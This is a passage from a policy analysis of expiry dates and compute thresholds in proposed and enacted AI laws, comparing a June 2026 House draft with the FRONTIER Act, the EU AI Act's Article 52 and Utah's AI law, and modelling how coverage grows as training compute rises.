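The draft drew opposition despite its expiry date. House Democrats rejected it within hours of its release, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), even though Trahan is a Democrat. Chip Roy, one of the Republicans in the Section 702 dispute, called federal preemption, or overriding state law, a "non-starter". In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a safety group said the plan did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI".

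Bullock considered the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought it overrode state laws so broadly that it would do more harm than good unless Congress changed it. A three-year limit is a weak answer to that objection, because if the federal rules were inadequate, developers could train several generations of models before the states could act again.

Cato objected to the time limit itself, while Trahan's office defended the override's expiry date as a way to keep Congress involved. The date was also meant to limit how long the states lost their powers, as a compromise with people who didn't want the states to lose them at all. The early reactions fit Underhill and Ayres's finding that expiry dates win over only some opponents.

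The draft would also renew the Cybersecurity Act of 2015, which contains the cyber information-sharing law, so a dispute over AI rules could delay that renewal.

### The FRONTIER Act drops the deadline

Rep. Obernolte introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026) in the U.S. House on July 23 with five original cosponsors, including Rep. Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill has no expiry date for its duties, its audit system or its override of state laws. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office doesn't list one either, and neither document explains why the sponsors dropped the expiry date.

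They changed much more than the expiry date.

| | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry of the main provisions | Three years after enactment | None |
| Minimum revenue for any duties | Over $50 million a year | None |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Who needs a licensed auditor's report every six months | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
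| Overridden state laws | Any that specifically regulate model development | Those on disclosure, outside audits and incident reports for catastrophic risks |
| Government power to suspend a model | None | Temporary emergency orders |

The bill would require more of small developers than the draft and less of medium-sized ones. A start-up that trained a model above 10^26 FLOP would have to publish a safety report even if it had no revenue. A company with $600 million in yearly revenue would no longer need the six-monthly assessments, but it would still need a yearly audit if it had spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years.

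*Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post comparing the two texts, expects the spending test to catch laboratories with little revenue and suggests it will reveal more about Safe Superintelligence, a secretive AI company. But the heavier duties apply only to developers that meet both the spending test and a revenue test of $50 million over three years, so a laboratory that spent billions but had no revenue would have only the lightest duties.

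The bill would let the Commerce Secretary suspend work on a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, a power that wasn't in the June draft. These orders would lapse after 45 or 90 days unless the Secretary took further steps. No federal official could restrict a frontier model on those grounds in any other way. This restriction would partly address orders like the one Anthropic received in June, but Commerce might still use export controls if it gave a different reason, such as stopping the transfer of technology to a foreign military.

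The override is much narrower and would probably spare California's law on training data, which isn't meant to reduce catastrophic risk. Its effect on existing frontier laws is less clear. The bill bars states from adopting or enforcing requirements that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers, and a state could argue that duties already in force aren't new. But Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, so the sponsors evidently mean to cover them.

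Safety advocates liked the revised bill better. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, praised its "narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions" in a statement published by Capitol Releases. The sponsors may have dropped the deadline partly because the revised bill took fewer powers from the states, so there was less need to promise to return them.

Another possible reason, also a guess, is that a Commerce official could raise the compute threshold and would have to review it at least every two years. The June draft left the threshold to Congress, so a renewal vote would have been the most likely time to change it. The sponsors may have thought a deadline unnecessary once an official could update it.

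Without an expiry date, Bullock's worry about locking in an inadequate framework is stronger in one respect, because no date is set for the states to regain their powers. The override also has no compute threshold, so if the official raised the federal threshold to 10^27 FLOP, a developer at 5 × 10^26 would lose its federal duties, but a state still couldn't require it to report on catastrophic risks. The states could fill that gap only if Congress changed the law, whereas under the June draft they could have filled a similar gap after three years.

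In August, Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, was pressing for a September committee vote on the FRONTIER Act and wanted to add language on containing AI models (Kelley 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Committees had approved eleven AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). If the FRONTIER Act doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

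Senators were negotiating a different bill that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, let the government block the release of unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The negotiators included John Thune, the Republican majority leader; Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. By mid-September they had published no text, so it wasn't clear whether any of these powers would expire.

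### From ten years to five to none

The three-year override followed a failed attempt to block state AI laws for longer. In May 2025, the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states for ten years from enforcing most laws regulating AI. Senators then tied the ban to federal broadband money. In late June, Cruz and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, agreed to cut the ban to five years and add exceptions, including one for child safety laws. Blackburn withdrew her support a day later, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

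The ban was temporary, so the states would have regained their powers when it ended, but it included no federal safety duties in return. A compromise that halved the term to win votes failed quickly because senators objected to what the states would lose in the meantime. The June 2026 draft offered a better trade, with a shorter term and federal duties for the largest developers. The FRONTIER Act then made the override permanent but applied it to fewer laws. The sponsors seem to have found that supporters of state regulation cared more about which laws they would lose than for how long.

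### Expiry dates meant for learning

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. The bill would require developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to take part in a Department of Energy testing program before releasing them. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The department would have about a year to propose a permanent system of federal oversight, based on what it learned from the tests.

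That expiry date was mainly for learning. The bill didn't override state laws, so its expiry wouldn't have returned any powers to the states. Seven years would give the department time to hire staff and test many models, but it is a long time to leave a compute threshold unchanged. At the price trend Heim and Koessler cite, a training run that costs $70 million today would cost about $7 million by the renewal vote. If the threshold stayed at 10^26, the program could by then cover many companies that the bill's sponsors didn't mean to test. To prevent that, Congress would have to act on the department's early proposal years before the deadline.

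Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act has reached an expiry date. It took effect in May 2024 and was due to end a year later. The law required businesses to tell consumers in some situations that they were dealing with generative AI, and it created a state office to study AI and test possible rules with companies. The office could temporarily relax some legal requirements for a company while observing how its new product worked. The short term suited this testing because legislators would soon have to decide how to act on the first lessons.

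In 2025 the Legislature moved the expiry date to July 2027. A separate bill that year narrowed the disclosure duties. Licensed professionals previously had to tell clients from the start that they were using generative AI. Under the bill, they had to do so only in high-risk interactions, such as those involving medical or financial advice. Other businesses had to disclose their use of it only when a consumer clearly asked.

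Utah's law has no compute threshold, and its duties are light enough that few people would have worried if it had lapsed. One year was also very little time to learn whether the disclosures helped consumers. Still, the Legislature extended and narrowed the law at the first deadline, which is what supporters of sunsets hope for. It used separate bills, so legislators could extend the law without accepting the changes.

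## Obligations that narrow or end as more models are covered

Under coverage-triggered expiry, a duty ends or narrows when a measure of coverage reaches a set point, rather than on a set date. For example, legislators could write a compute rule that releases the smallest developers once it covers more than ten developers. The rule would then narrow without a vote, whereas Utah's legislators narrowed their AI law by passing another bill. How much narrowing a rule needs depends on how fast new models cross its threshold.

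### How fast models cross a fixed threshold

In *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a range of fourfold to sixfold. The fourfold rate that Heim and Koessler report is at the low end of that range. The largest training run Epoch AI lists is for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If fivefold growth continued after that, the largest run at the end of 2026 would be about ten times bigger than Grok 4's.

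Chip performance per dollar has also improved faster than Heim and Koessler assumed, doubling every 1.7 years since 2023 instead of every 2.1 years. At that rate, a training run that costs $70 million today would cost about $21 million in three years instead of $26 million.

Epoch AI lists 33 models that probably used at least 10^25 FLOP. It estimates that two of them, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, used more than 10^26, though it calls the Claude figure speculative. The list stops around mid-2025, so the current totals must be higher.

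In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (April 2025), Kumar and Manning used Epoch AI's data to forecast how many models would exceed each threshold by 2028. They first expected the total computation that companies use for AI to grow by a factor of about 4.1 a year. This was a weighted average of a published forecast (3.4) and the historical rate (6.3), and they chose the weights by judgment. They then assumed that 40 percent of this computation would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in 2027 and 2028.

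The last step of the forecast divides training compute among models of different sizes, using the pattern from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest one used about 90 percent of training compute. The forecast gives a range of results from 1,000 runs with different assumptions.

| By the end of | Models above 10^25 FLOP (90% range) | Models above 10^26 FLOP (90% range) |
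|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

On the middle forecast, a three-year rule that took effect at the end of 2025 would cover 7 models above 10^26 FLOP at the start and 81 by its renewal vote. A particular country's law could cover fewer, because some developers release models only in other countries, or more, if it counts modified versions of a model separately.

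The forecast has been reasonably accurate so far. Its ranges matched the actual counts for 2020 to 2023, but this is weak evidence because the researchers built the forecast from data for those years. Epoch AI counted 33 models in mid-2025, which fits the forecast range of 32 to 64 for the end of that year. In October 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that outside analysts put only a few models above 10^26, which fits the lower part of the forecast range for that threshold.

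The forecast for 2026 is harder to check. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that the most capable AI systems are also the least transparent, and that developers released fewer notable models in 2025 than in 2024. The true count could therefore be below the forecast, or developers could be crossing the threshold without saying so. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) used a different method and reached a similar middle estimate of about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with low and high scenarios of about 10 and 80.

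### Three years with a threshold of 10^26

Suppose a legislature passes a rule with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP when the largest training run is 5 × 10^26, and the largest run then grows fourfold a year. The last column of the table shows a threshold that starts at the same level but stays at one-fifth of the largest run.

| Year | Largest run (FLOP) | Compared with 10^26 | One-fifth of the largest run |
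|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 × 10^26 | 5 times | 10^26 |
| 1 | 2 × 10^27 | 20 times | 4 × 10^26 |
| 2 | 8 × 10^27 | 80 times | 1.6 × 10^27 |
| 3 | 3.2 × 10^28 | 320 times | 6.4 × 10^27 |

A three-year sunset clause does not stop the rule from covering more models every month, and legislators don't have to respond until the three years are up. With fivefold growth, the largest training run in year 3 would use 625 times the threshold amount of compute.

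Growth could also slow. Epoch AI estimates that longer training runs have contributed about a third of the growth in compute since 2018, and that runs will reach a practical limit of about nine months around 2027. Without that contribution, fourfold growth would fall to about 2.5-fold. The largest run in year 3 would still be about 80 times the threshold.

By the end of 2027, training a 10^26 FLOP model could be a minor project for a large company. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expects one Microsoft site to be able to do over 225 GPT-4-scale runs a month by then. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so the site could train about 47 models of 10^26 FLOP every month.

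### A threshold that follows the largest run

Kumar and Manning describe thresholds set relative to the largest model to date. A regulator could, for instance, identify the largest existing model every three months and apply the rule to any new model within a factor of ten of it. They forecast that 14 to 16 new models a year would meet this test from 2025 to 2028, with a 90 percent range of about 6 to 35. A stricter test, within a factor of about three, would cover 6 to 8 a year. The one-fifth threshold in the example falls between these two.

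This threshold would rise without a vote or a new regulation, so nobody could hold up the change to demand something else. But the number of covered models would stay steady only if the rule stopped covering older models once they fell below the threshold. If the rule added 15 models each year and dropped none, it would cover 60 after four years.

California's law seems to keep covering older models. JD Supra's *California SB 53* says a company that qualifies as a frontier developer for a model keeps its duties for that model even if its later compute use falls below the threshold. A legislature that wanted a relative threshold to limit coverage would have to say that models can stop being covered.

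The regulator would also need to know the size of the largest run, which its developer may want to keep secret. Even the estimates that Epoch AI labels "Confident" can be wrong by a factor of three in either direction. If the largest run is publicly estimated at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the true size could be from 1.7 × 10^26 to 1.5 × 10^27. A threshold of one-fifth of the largest run would then be between 3.3 × 10^25 and 3 × 10^26, so a developer planning a run of 10^26 couldn't tell whether the rule would apply.

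A regulator that received compute reports could fix much of this by publishing the threshold as a number at the start of each period. It would still have to guess about foreign developers that don't report to it.

One company could also move the threshold for everyone. If a developer trained a model with 10^28 FLOP in year 1, instead of the expected 2 × 10^27, the threshold would rise to 2 × 10^27 instead of 4 × 10^26. Developers with models between those two thresholds would lose their safety duties, though their models would be no safer than before.

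### A limit on the number of developers

A legislature could limit coverage more directly by, for example, applying a rule only to the ten developers with the largest training runs. No law or bill discussed here does this. Epoch AI uses a similar method in its database, labeling a model "frontier" if it was among the top ten by training compute when it came out.

Suppose ten developers have trained models using more than 10^26 FLOP in year 0, and forty have by year 3. A limit of ten developers would automatically release the other thirty, and the regulator would know years ahead how many developers it had to supervise. But the tenth and eleventh developers might have almost identical models, and only the tenth would have to test its model for dangers.

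It is also hard to choose in advance how many models a rule should cover. In Epoch AI's scenarios for 2030, between 3 and 56 notable models are trained with at least a tenth of the compute used for the largest run. If legislators limited the rule to the ten largest models each year, it would cover seven models below that level in the lowest scenario and miss 46 above it in the highest.

Companies could try to influence the ranking. The developer in tenth place might delay a large run until a rival overtook it. If the law counted models instead of developers, a large company could release several versions of its biggest model and fill most of the ten places, leaving its rivals with no duties. Lawmakers could prevent that by counting all versions from one training run as a single model, as Epoch AI's forecast does.

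A rule that ended completely at a set count would be even easier to manipulate. Suppose it ended once 50 models had been trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and there were already 46. Companies that wanted to end the rule could train four more. At the year-3 price of $21 million each, this would cost about $84 million, which the largest developers could easily afford.

Companies may also try to evade fixed thresholds. Brookings reports that some critics of SB 53 expect companies to stay just below 10^26 FLOP or restructure to avoid its revenue test. But unlike evading a fixed threshold, manipulating a limit can change other companies' duties as well as the company's own.

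### A threshold that can only rise

Section 3(f) of the FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, would let the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security raise the bill's compute, revenue, and spending thresholds by regulation, but not lower the figures that Congress set. At least every two years, the Under Secretary would have to review the thresholds, decide whether an increase was warranted, and publish the decision with reasons.

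This would avoid the silence that followed the French and German requests for a higher EU threshold. The official could still decide against an increase, but would have to explain why. But if the official missed the review, the threshold would stay at 10^26 and cover a growing number of models.

An increase could take effect no sooner than 180 days after the final regulation was published. Suppose the official publishes a regulation at the end of year 2 that raises the threshold to 1.6 × 10^27, one-fifth of the largest run at the time. By the time the increase takes effect, the largest run has doubled, so the threshold is one-tenth of it. By the end of year 3, it is one-twentieth. The official could allow for this by choosing a higher threshold, but would have to predict how fast training runs will grow.

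A wrong prediction could be hard to correct, because the bill lets the official raise thresholds but doesn't say whether the official can later reverse an increase. A cautious official might therefore raise the threshold less than the evidence supports, which would keep more companies under the rule.

The criteria also conflict with the official's power. The official would have to choose the threshold that best separated developers whose work poses catastrophic risk from those whose work doesn't, taking into account advances in algorithms. Those advances are a reason to lower a threshold, but only Congress could do that.

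ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that a federal law needs an agency that can adjust which models and developers it covers, because Congress can take years to update a law even when members agree on the change. The FRONTIER Act would let an agency narrow coverage but not extend it to smaller models. This would protect a company with a small model from an official who wanted to regulate it, but the public would have to rely on Congress if that model turned out to be dangerous.

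The spending thresholds would also need attention. Epoch AI estimates that training costs have been rising 3.5-fold a year. If its spending grew at that rate, a company that had spent $100 million on AI development over three years would pass the bill's $1 billion threshold in about two years. It would then need a yearly audit if it also met the revenue test.

### Releasing one model at a time

A regulator can also keep the threshold and lift the obligations on individual models. Under Article 52 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk, and the provider can ask it to reassess that designation. The provider must wait at least six months after the designation and give detailed new reasons. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait at least another six months before asking again.

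Suppose a regulator with this power designated a model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP in year 0. By year 3 the largest training run is more than 260 times bigger, and the provider could point out that many newer models have the same abilities. The regulator could end the model's designation without exempting a new model of the same size that had been trained with better methods and was more dangerous.

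Removing forty outdated models from the rule would take forty requests, and a model stays covered if its provider doesn't ask or the Commission doesn't agree. The wording of Article 52 also limits reassessment to models the Commission has designated individually. It gives no explicit right to reassessment for models that came under the Act by crossing the compute threshold, even once they have become ordinary.

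Article 52 would at least make growth in coverage easier to see. It requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date (copy of the article from the law firm Hannes Snellman), so anyone could count how many models the rule covers each year.

### Orders that lapse after 45 or 90 days

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would put short time limits on individual orders rather than on the whole rule. The Commerce Secretary could issue a provisional order to suspend or restrict a frontier model after a preliminary judgment that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The order would lapse after 45 days at most. To continue it, the Secretary would need a written finding that set out the facts, and the resulting final order would lapse after 90 days.

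The Secretary could renew a final order any number of times, for up to 90 days each time, but each renewal would need a new finding based on the facts at that time. Keeping a model suspended for three years would therefore take twelve findings, while a three-year sunset clause would require one vote over the same period.

As with national emergencies, the official who uses the power would also decide whether to renew it. The bill adds some checks that the emergency law doesn't have. The Secretary would have to publish final orders and renewals, apart from sensitive details, and lift an order once the risk had passed. Congress would get a copy of every order within three days. A developer could challenge a final order in court, which could overturn it if it was arbitrary or unlawful.

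Courts generally couldn't review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, unless the developer made a constitutional claim. The June 2026 order to Anthropic lasted eighteen days. Under Section 8, an order that short could end before a court had a chance to examine the evidence, though the developer could ask the Secretary for a hearing.

These time limits would apply only to the emergency orders. The reporting duties would continue, and the Secretary would be able to suspend more models as more crossed 10^26 FLOP.

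| Design | Where it comes from | Result in year 3 of the example | If officials do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-fifth of the largest run | Based on Kumar and Manning | Threshold of 6.4 × 10^27 | The threshold rises, if someone measures the largest run |
| Limit of ten developers | Illustration | Ten covered, thirty released | The limit still applies, if someone keeps the ranking |
| Upward-only adjustment | FRONTIER Act, Section 3(f) | Threshold of 1.6 × 10^27, if the official raised it after two years | The threshold stays at 10^26 |
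| Reassessment of one model | EU AI Act, Article 52 | Threshold of 10^26, with some designated models released | The model stays under the rule |
| Orders that lapse | FRONTIER Act, Section 8 | Threshold of 10^26, with orders only where the Secretary has renewed them | The order ends, but other duties continue |

### Dangerous models below a rising threshold

Any design that raises the threshold assumes that models below it no longer need the same attention. This is doubtful because better algorithms let developers train equally capable models with less compute. If algorithmic progress keeps doubling training efficiency every nine months, training will be 16 times as efficient by year 3.

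In year 3 of the example, a developer could train a model with just under 6.4 × 10^27 FLOP and stay below the one-fifth threshold. With the better algorithms, that model would match one trained with about 10^29 FLOP using year-0 methods, which is about 200 times the compute of the largest run when the legislature passed the rule. If legislators thought the largest models of year 0 were dangerous enough to need safety tests, they would need a good reason to exempt this one.

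Training compute can also fail to pick out the most capable models. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that new training methods let developers reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the computation in the main training stage. This let OpenAI make GPT-5 better than GPT-4.5 at many useful tasks, probably with less training compute. A threshold that tracked the largest training run could have covered GPT-4.5 but not GPT-5.

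Dangerous abilities also spread quickly to models behind the frontier. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the best open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify, was six to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities.

Kumar and Manning point out that the choice between fixed and relative thresholds depends partly on whether risk comes from a model's absolute compute or its position relative to the frontier. In cybersecurity, companies with the newest models might find and fix the flaws that an older model could exploit. But a model that can help someone make a biological weapon doesn't become safer because a larger model exists. A relative threshold is therefore easier to defend for cybersecurity risks than for biological weapons risks.

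Legislators could respond by applying the expensive duties to fewer developers and keeping the cheap ones for the rest. For example, developers that train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP could file a short report, while only those using more than one-fifth of the compute of the largest training run would need outside audits. The regulator would still hear about smaller models with dangerous abilities. But the number of short reports would keep growing, so this approach would suit people who mainly object to the cost of regulation better than those who want few companies to deal with the government at all.

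### Fewer companies under stronger rules

None of these thresholds limits what a government can demand from the companies they still cover. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary could raise the compute threshold but not lower it. The Under Secretary would also write the minimum requirements for large developers' safety plans, review them every year and update them as needed. These updates could add requirements without a vote in Congress, so after several years the law might cover fewer companies but require much more of each.

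A higher threshold could even expose a developer to restrictions under other laws. The bill bans restricting a model over imminent catastrophic risk except through Section 8, but this ban protects only models above the compute threshold. If the Under Secretary raised the threshold to 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP, a model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP would no longer be subject to Section 8 orders. The bill would also no longer stop Commerce from restricting that model on the same grounds under another law, such as the export law Commerce used against Anthropic.
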